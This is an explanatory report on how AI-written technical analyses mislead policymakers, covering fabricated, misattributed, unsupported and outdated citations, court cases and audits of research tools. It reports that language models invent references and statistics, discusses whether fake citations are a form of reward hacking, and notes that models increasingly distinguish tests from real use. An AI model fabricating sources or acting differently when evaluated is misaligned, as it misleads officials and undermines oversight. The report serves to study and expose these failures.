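# How AI-Generated Technical Analyses Distort Policymakers' Understanding of Frontier AI Models

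## What the problem is and how technical analysis reaches policymakers

Governments that regulate, buy or defend against artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical analysis, meaning written accounts of how AI models work, what they can do and what harm they might cause. AI models now write some of that analysis, wholly or in part, and some of it is wrong even though it reads well and cites many sources. False references have already reached official documents. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) recounts how South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. The problem is worst in analysis of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because those models change quickly and their makers keep much about them private.

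### One sentence, four ways to be wrong

Suppose a briefing paper for a legislative committee contains this line and this footnote, both invented here as an illustration:

> Frontier AI models cannot reliably finish coding tasks that would take a programmer more than ten minutes.
>
> *Footnote: Hale and Osei, "Task Length in Coding Agents", 2025.*

If no such paper exists, the committee's reference is fabricated. If the paper exists but the reference gives the wrong names, title or link, it is misattributed. A reference is also misattributed if it credits a real work with something it does not contain, such as a ten-minute figure that Hale and Osei never gave.

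Now suppose the footnote is correct and the ten-minute figure does appear in the paper, but Hale and Osei tested one small, cheap model. A result for that model does not support a statement about frontier models, so the committee is reading an unsupported claim. The line between unsupported claims and misattribution is a bit blurry, because one mistake can make a footnote misattributed and the sentence that relies on it unsupported.

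Or the source does support the sentence, and the sentence was true when Hale and Osei wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, said that in February 2026 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. The committee's sentence was therefore roughly right in early 2025 but out of date a year later. The half-hour figure is now out of date too.

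The quality of a footnote does not show whether the sentence it supports is true. A writer may know something and invent the support for it, and a false sentence can have a perfect footnote. The faults also take different work to catch. A catalogue search will usually expose a fabricated reference within minutes, but finding an unsupported claim requires reading the paper. Checking the footnote will not reveal a stale claim, because the evidence against it is in later work that the footnote does not mention.

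Courts produce some of the most careful counts of these faults, because lawyers have every motive to check an opponent's references and judges put their findings in writing. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court listed twenty problem authorities in one side's brief. Four were cases that did not exist. Six had incorrect citations, several of them with invented quotations as well. Three were real statutes or court rules with invented quotations, and seven were real cases that did not contain the quotation or holding the lawyer attributed to them. A search for nonexistent works alone would have caught only the first four. Even counting the nonexistent cases takes some judgement. "Kennedy v. Kennedy" is the name of a real unpublished opinion from 2019, but the volume and page number in the brief do not match it, and the opinion does not discuss parenting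 time, the subject for which the lawyer cited it.

### What a frontier model is, and what outsiders can check

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some products, called research tools here, also search the web and return a report with references.

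This process can mislead people without anyone intending to deceive them. In February 2025, Google's AI search summary presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers, though nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone. Shao (2025), who gives this example in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that people who study misinformation usually look for a motive or a bias behind a falsehood, but in cases like this they may find neither.

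Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The models that qualify keep changing, so an undated claim about "frontier models" leaves unclear which models it covers.

Claims about these models come in three sorts, and analyses often slide from one to another:

- An architecture claim concerns how developers built the model, for example that it has two trillion parameters.
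- A capability claim concerns what the model can or cannot do, for example that it can write working code to break into a hospital's network.
- A risk claim concerns the harm that may follow, for example that hospitals will suffer more break-ins.

Size alone does not determine what a model can do, so a claim that a model can write code for breaking into computer systems has to be tested, not inferred from its parameter count. Even an accurate account of that capability shows very little about the risk of more hospital break-ins without evidence of who wants to attack hospitals, what those people lack besides code, and how well the hospitals defend themselves.

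Capability claims are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to a model can give it a task and look at the result. Evaluators (organizations that test models themselves, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute) do this systematically. Developers also publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests, abilities and risks.

That evidence has gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Companies tended to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but often with too little detail about method for anyone else to repeat them, and only some gave outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may score higher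 than its abilities warrant. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Claims about architecture are harder to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and what happens after release. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The team changed many of its questions between the two years, so the averages are not fully comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

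Models with downloadable parameters are a partial exception, since anyone can count the parameters and inspect the design, but their developers do not always disclose the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers, averaged 30.

A reader can therefore roughly test a figure in a briefing by asking whether a public document could have supplied it. An exact score on a named benchmark could usually have come from a system card or an evaluator's report, but an exact parameter count for a closed model may have no public document behind it. The developer may have announced the count, or the writer may be repeating a leak or an outside estimate. If not, it is fair to ask where the number came from.

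### The routes to a decision

Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to those risks. Officials cannot wait for conclusive research, so they work from whatever analysis has reached them.

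Technical analysis most commonly reaches policymakers through staff briefings. An aide or ministry analyst condenses a handful of documents into a page or two, and tends to cut the footnotes first. Governments also pay consultants for reports, but officials receive the finished product and see little of the drafting.

Think tanks and academics publish without a commission, hoping that someone in government will use their work, which sometimes happens. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of their index contributed to the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

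Agencies publish reports under their own names, and other officials cite them as authorities. How thoroughly these reports are checked varies enormously. The *International AI Safety Report* went through outside specialists, then a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, then senior advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society. Few agencies could check a routine paper that thoroughly. Legislators also hear testimony and receive written submissions, and almost anyone can put a technical claim on the record in an open consultation.

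Technical analysis reaches policymakers most directly when an official asks a chatbot a question. The answer has no named author or reviewer, and in some places this practice is already routine. George reports that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built tool that applies generative AI to openly available material, even though the CIA's chief technology officer has warned that today's models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Some officials may get answers this way without noticing. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% recognised that they had. An official who reads the summary at the top of a page of search results may well be reading a language model's answer.

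These routes connect. Suppose a consultant's research tool produces the ten-minute sentence, a think tank quotes the consultant, and an aide briefs a minister from the think tank's paper. The aide and the minister can both truthfully say that they did not use AI. The series of documents from the first evidence to the final reader is a source chain, and any change in the sentence's meaning, scope or certainty along the way is claim drift.

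### How anyone knows that AI was involved

Evidence that a text came from a language model falls into three grades.

AI involvement is *admitted* when the authors say so. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal that contained invented witnesses and invented police testimony. Aarons said he had prepared the brief with help from ChatGPT (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*).

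AI use is *marked* when the text contains traces left by a tool. George describes a US government report on children's health in which the *Washington Post* found dozens of footnotes containing the string "oaicite", a by-product of generating citations with OpenAI's software. Such a mark is strong evidence that AI was used for the footnote, but weaker evidence about the paragraph above, which a person may have written before asking a chatbot for sources.

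AI use is *inferred* when only the errors or the style suggest it. This grade is common, and people easily mistake it for a firmer one. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, had gathered 1,455 cases by May 2026. Charlotin says it includes decisions in which AI use was "established or merely alleged". Entries name the tool where it is known, and many others read "Implied". In one of those, an Australian appeal, the judges remarked that a man without a lawyer had perhaps had help from a program such as ChatGPT. According to Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Charlotin uses "implied" when the court suspects AI use and nobody has confessed to it. Burton counted 195 such cases, against 89 in which someone confessed without naming the tool. The database's total is therefore not a count of proven AI fabrications.

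False references alone don't prove that AI wrote a document, because people produced them long before language models existed. Writers copy citations from other bibliographies without opening the work, or confuse two half-remembered papers, and some deliberately invent sources. AI-detection software can't move a case out of the inferred grade either. George notes that these detectors remain imperfect and that a false alarm can unfairly damage a reputation. The pattern of errors does provide some evidence. Twenty faulty citations in one brief, along with fluent quotations that appear nowhere else, make a much stronger case for AI use than two do.

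A denial also doesn't settle whether a text was AI-generated. The lawyer in *Prososki*, Greg Lake, told the court that he had not used AI, and blamed a cracked laptop screen and careless copying from a legal database. The judges called the material "potentially AI-generated" but made no finding, because their analysis would be the same either way. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) went further than the opinion by dropping "potentially" from its headline. The headline turned out to be right. Lake eventually admitted to using generative AI and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment", according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. He made the admission in an affidavit, according to Divorce.law, a legal website drawing on a local television report.

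*State v. Smith*, which the same court decided on December 4, 2026, has had no such resolution. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the judges found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer conceded that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked properly, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She also said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the citations came from.

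A fictitious case is useless to the people who had to rely on that brief, whoever invented it, but anyone counting how often AI is to blame needs to know its origin. Newswire.nz, which produced the article that Newsroom America carried, found *State v. Smith* in Axis Intelligence's tracker of AI failures, where it was one of 48 supposedly documented incidents. The entry correctly recorded the lawyer's denial but still listed generative AI as the system responsible, although Axis's published rules exclude judgments that leave the origin of a false citation open. On the evidence so far, an accurate entry would list two fictitious citations of unknown origin.

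## How language models produce false references and unsupported claims

Nobody has established where the two fictitious cases in *State v. Smith* came from, but researchers understand fairly well how a language model could produce such cases. A model generates real and fictitious references the same way, by predicting likely text. Whether a reference matches a real work depends largely on how often that work's details appeared in the training text.

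### A reference written from memory

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running without web access, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a neatly formatted citation for a 2010 article that does not exist, with four authors, a title, a journal, a volume and a page range.

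A model writes a reference from left to right, and each piece narrows what is likely to follow. The requested reference began with a surname, and the marketing topic made some surnames likelier than others. GPT-4.1 wrote "Chitturi" and then "Raghunathan", two names from a real study. Those names and the topic made a title about customer data likely. The title opens with "RFM and CLV", which Niimi traced to a different real paper, and the rest of it is invented. The journal is real, but the volume and page numbers are false, and almost any small numbers would have looked right there. Nothing in this process checks the reference against a library catalogue, so the model can cite an article that doesn't exist even though each part of the reference was a likely choice.

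Each part of a reference can also be wrong separately. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. In 7,581 of the 24,518 responses, the title belonged to a real paper and an identifier (a PubMed number or a DOI, which are permanent codes for publications) led to it. Among those responses, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. The models typically gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. In other responses, the identifier was wrong. For example, one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

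### Why well-known papers come out better

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely each generated reference resembled the true record. The scores rose with the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so the score rose about as much from 10 citations to 100 as from 100 to 1,000.

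Niimi then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores. The curve's constants, −2.360 and 0.523, put its midpoint at 2.360 / 0.523 ≈ 4.51 on a natural-logarithm scale, or about 90 citations. Around there, the model begins to shift from assembling a plausible record to recalling the actual one. The least-cited paper whose record the model copied almost perfectly had 1,248 citations, but this second threshold could easily change with another sample. Both figures come from one model and one discipline, and both use citations as a proxy for how often a record appeared in the training text, which outsiders cannot count.

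Titles and first authors in generated references were often right even for moderately cited papers, while co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many places but rarely giving its other details outside a reference list. That would also explain the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found.

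Niimi's result for publication years, which showed almost no link with citation counts, is harder to interpret. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a topic was active and picks a year to fit. But Niimi asked for "recent" papers in the prompt and used 2023 as the sample year in its template, so the model may have taken the year from there. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints as representative errors are dated 2023, while the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

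Language models can still invent references to the work of famous researchers. One of those four references credits Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced a well-known image-generation method, with a "review" that they never wrote. They did write two heavily cited papers with nearly identical titles, and other people wrote surveys of the method. GPT-4.1 seems to have combined the papers and surveys into one reference.

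Recent work is especially hard for a model to recall because it has had little time to gather citations and may be newer than the model's training text. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the share of fabricated references rose with their stated publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025.

### Why models guess

None of this explains why a model fills in details of a paper it has memorized poorly instead of leaving them blank. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave any uncertain field empty, but it still produced 17 references to papers that do not exist.

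Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 marks on average, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses a mark, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 marks on average, so leaving a blank is better. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train and test models mostly with the first kind of scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings guide a model's later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

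This account is plausible, but the evidence that it explains false references in particular is incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions from law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation, to twelve versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the versions that had only learned to predict text to 56.7% in those with further training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in the original ones, and the gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for sources tends to produce a longer answer, which leaves more room for error, but a comparison with requests for length alone showed that length did not account for the whole effect.

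Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it did not. Training to follow instructions could explain the results just as well, since a model trained this way will supply citations when asked. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed with it. Under either explanation, adding "include references" to a request can itself cause models like these, which are much smaller than frontier models, to produce false references.

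Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses to Topaz and colleagues, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 15%, and the other 24 models almost never did. This makes fabrication rates harder to compare between models. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10% of all its responses, but the rate was 21% among the responses in which it gave a reference.

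### How often references are fabricated

The most often quoted figures are now old. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced were fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Linardon and colleagues' 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health* found that GPT-4o fabricated about one in five references, and that rate was also higher for more obscure topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives the study's rates as 6% for major depressive disorder and 28–29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

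Topaz and colleagues tested models in April and July 2026 and found fabricated references in 55% of all responses. That average covers models ranging from large commercial ones to Ministral 3B, a very small model that fabricated references 98% of the time. The rate was 35% for the five models first released in 2026. No model got every detail right in more than 55% of its responses.

A 2026 model did much better, though on a different test. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title and abstract of each of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references, again without search. They could match 78% of the references to real publications when the model used little computation, and 85% when it used more. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the unmatched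 references may be real works that the databases lack.

Topaz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which named a real paper with a working identifier 76% of the time but got every detail right only 48% of the time. Mobini and colleagues had let the model choose any relevant works, so it could fall back on famous ones, and their matching rules tolerated some wrong co-authors. Topaz and colleagues instead asked for a reference to fit one particular gap, and in 50 of their 69 passages the reference they had removed was itself a published fabrication. A claim that "AI invents a fifth of its references" therefore means little without the model, the subject and the task.

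A steady or falling fabrication rate can also hide a growing number of false references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more, so each answer contained more fabricated references, even where the share of fabrications had not risen. The paper speculates that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they retrieve, and that the models keep citing sources when they don't have those tools.

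### What search fixes and what it leaves

A model that can search the web can copy a reference from a real page, but it still makes mistakes in copying. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format many researchers use for bibliographies. The models searched the web for 97% of the entries. They got 84% of the individual fields right, but only 51% of the entries were entirely correct.

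Few of the errors were fabrications. The models omitted 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, fabricated 1.8%, and took 1.0% from a different paper or another version of the same one. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had one or two bad fields, such as a wrong issue number. In 14, the model had evidently described a different paper, so several fields were wrong together. The remaining 463 were a mixture.

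The models got 93% of fields right for famous papers, 82% for little-cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models still relied on memory after a search. Part of the drop for the newest papers probably occurred because search services had not yet indexed them properly.

Their remedy was clibib, a small program that fetches a paper's official record from publishers' databases. When GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while they searched, field accuracy rose from 81% to 85%, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. The results were better when the program looked up the record after the model had finished its draft, and the model then revised the draft against the record. Across all three models, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%, and the revision introduced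 errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields. The revision fixed 58% of the entries with isolated errors but only 14% of those describing the wrong paper. These figures may slightly overstate the program's benefit, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used it to build much of their answer key.

### Citation recall and precision

Even a perfect BibTeX entry shows only that a paper exists. Researchers use two measures to assess whether the sources in a report bear out what it says:

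- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support. A claim that needs a citation and has none counts against it.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

In a report with 20 claims and 25 citations, a reader might check every source and find that the citations fully support 14 of the claims, and that 20 of the citations support the claim beside them. Recall is then 14/20, or 70%, and precision is 20/25, or 80%. There can be more good citations than supported claims because some claims have two good citations and a citation may support only part of a compound claim.

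Precision and recall can differ widely. A report with 20 claims and a single, accurate citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. A reader who spot-checks footnotes is estimating only precision, and could be reassured by a report that leaves most of its claims unsupported.

### What audits of research tools have found

With research tools, the commonest fault is no longer a source that does not exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, drawing on a pool of 130 research questions. For each pairing of a claim with a citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The last of these comes close to citation precision. Five of the models did as follows:

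| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's citations almost always lead to a real page on the right subject, but about half the time the page does not support the claim. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another AI model judged the citations, although Onweller and colleagues first reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which may include claims the citation was not meant to support.

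Language models still invent some links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested links from ten older models and tools, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were dead and had never appeared in the archive, so they had probably never existed. Google's research tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate at 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a dead link for a statement about counting bus passengers from video.

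A reference that links to a real but wrong paper can be harder to notice than an invented one. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave models access to biomedical databases and asked them unanswered scientific questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited did not lead to a real paper. An AI judge rated 15.9% of the rest as leading to a paper that did not support the claim, and a judge from another model family put the share at 10.6%. In one answer, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, citing a PubMed identifier. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

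Language models can cite sources less accurately when they search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make, from 2 to 150. As the number rose, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that a model with more pages to combine confuses which page each claim came from.

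An earlier audit suggests the opposite, at least for one product. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to commercial tools through their ordinary web pages for *DeepTRACE*. GPT-5 listed no supporting source for 12.5% of its relevant statements in OpenAI's research mode, which searches at length, compared with 58.9% in the quicker search mode. Long research can evidently produce well-supported answers, so the decline that Onweller and colleagues measured may be partly due to the particular research program they built around the models.

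Other research tools did much worse in the same audit. The share of unsupported statements was 54% for Gemini, 75% for YouChat, 90% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. The highest figures may be too high, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with human checkers (a correlation of 0.62) and about 15% of the web addresses could not be opened, so a statement that rested on one of those pages would have counted as unsupported. The ranking of products is also more than a year old. Even if the true figures were half as large, readers could not safely take a long list of sources as evidence that someone had checked the text against them.

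### Where the errors enter

A research tool usually divides its work among several programs, each running a model. One condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed versions, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. It examined three open-source tools on 20 research tasks and measured citation recall, the share of claims needing support that fully have it. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. On a larger set of 50 tasks, AI-Q's footnotes were mostly sound, with a precision of 87.6%, but its recall was only 64.5%.

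Hirsch and colleagues then traced each unsupported sentence back to the program that had introduced the fault. When AI-Q copied an extract from a single page, problems arose in only 3.8% of cases, but when it wrote notes that combined several pages, 71% of the sampled sentences were faulty. Most of the faults in the finished reports nevertheless arose at the last stage, where the orchestrator dropped a citation, gave an incomplete set or used a note that had never had a citation. Roughly three in ten were more serious, because the sentence made a claim that was not in the material. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, nearly all the faults were this serious. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources.

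Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the notes raised recall to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. Telling it not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much and precision to 91.0%. The recall gains of about five points could be due to chance, because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. With either change, close to a third of the claims still lacked full support.

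Recall and precision also don't measure what a report leaves out. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Schultz had already compiled a list of 102 such articles. The best tool found 42, and the five together found 57. Much of the shortfall was due to limited access. After Al Kalbani logged in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

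Three tools also made errors when Al Kalbani and colleagues gave them all 102 articles to read. The tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the plume in any depth, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the other 84 in the same class, although those articles mentioned it only in passing.

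## Why AI-written accounts of frontier models go wrong

A language model writing about frontier models can make the same mistakes it makes on other subjects, plus a few specific to this one. Developers keep the designs of their best models secret, so much of what people write about those designs is guesswork. Frontier models also improve so quickly that a language model's training text mostly describes older ones. Test scores for frontier models depend on details that summaries tend to omit.

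### Rumours about size and design

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, its model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In August 2021, *Wired* quoted Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who said he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion, some 570 times as many. His remark was secondhand, and GPT-4 did not exist yet. By the winter of 2022–23, people on social media were sharing a chart that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the chart in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit", *The Verge* reported.

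OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later and withheld its size, citing competition and safety. Altman had denied one number without giving another, which left plenty of room for new estimates. A careful writer looking for a source for the 100 trillion figure would also have found one in a respected magazine.

Language models learn from the same web pages. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 recalled highly cited papers best. Models presumably also recall a widely repeated rumour better than a denial that fewer people repeat.

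Developers also withhold from the public much of what evaluators see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

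Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, keeps little of that caution. It describes the assessment as a "heavily redacted" study claiming that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. An AI-written briefing that shortened this description further could easily omit the redactions and keep only the factor of two, and nobody outside the two organizations could fully check that figure.

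### How fast a capability claim goes out of date

Developers stop adding text to a model's training data months before they release the model, and people use it for months afterward. If the data end six months before release and an analyst requests a briefing six months after release, the model's information about rival models is at least a year old unless it searches the web. The briefing may still describe those rivals as "the latest models".

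Searching helps only if the model finds recent pages and takes their dates into account. For example, the March 2025 abstract of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives "current" frontier models a time horizon of around 50 minutes, but the abstract of a later version gives about 110 minutes. A writer could quote either abstract word for word, with a correct reference, and still mislead a reader in 2026.

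A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

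In November 2026, METR reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If they double every *d* months, a figure that is *t* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). For a year-old figure that is 2^(12/3.6), or about ten. The 2025 paper had estimated a slower doubling time of about seven months, and the difference matters a great deal:

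| Age of the figure | Too low by, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Too low by, if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The measurements roughly agree with the faster rate. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated about sixfold growth in the nine months since its publication, or one doubling every 3.5 months. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours. That is about 32 times the 50 minutes of March 2025, or one doubling every four months, though METR had added new and harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

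The individual measurements are too rough to justify multiplying an old figure by ten and publishing the result. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, so the uncertainty about a single model is as large as a year of growth. The METR author admits having "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

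The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

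The rate has changed and may change again. When METR (2026) compared its old and new task suites in January, the doubling time over the whole period was about 196 days on both. On the old suite, it was about 165 days when calculated from 2023 onward. A forecast based on the last few months of data assumes that whatever caused the recent speed will continue.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also reflects a larger gain in ability at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for the models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

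Whether an old claim about AI is out of date depends most on its subject. A year-old claim about coding is almost certainly stale, but one about legal judgement may not be. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them convenient for training, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. According to the METR author, horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

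Exam scores have become just as outdated. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. When its creators published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that a model scored 74.2% with tools such as web search. The tools account for some of the difference, but a briefing that still gives 8% as AI's best score is badly wrong.

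### What happens to a score in a summary

An article published ten days after that announcement shows how new writing can repeat an outdated number. The key points at the top of *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) include the claim that human experts "still outscore the best AI by more than 40 points" on Humanity's Last Exam. The next point compares an expert average of around 90% with 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best result without tools. Voss explains only further down that the 46.9% dates from April 2026, and mentions there that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 57.2% with tools. The gap between the expert average and the 74.2% for Fable 5.2, the model in the headline, is about 16 points.

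Nothing on the page shows that AI wrote it, and a person in a hurry could easily have written it. It serves here as an example of what a research tool might retrieve. The page is recent and names the latest model, so restricting a search to recent pages would not filter it out. Its sentence about "the best AI" leaves out the month and the fact that the models had no tools.

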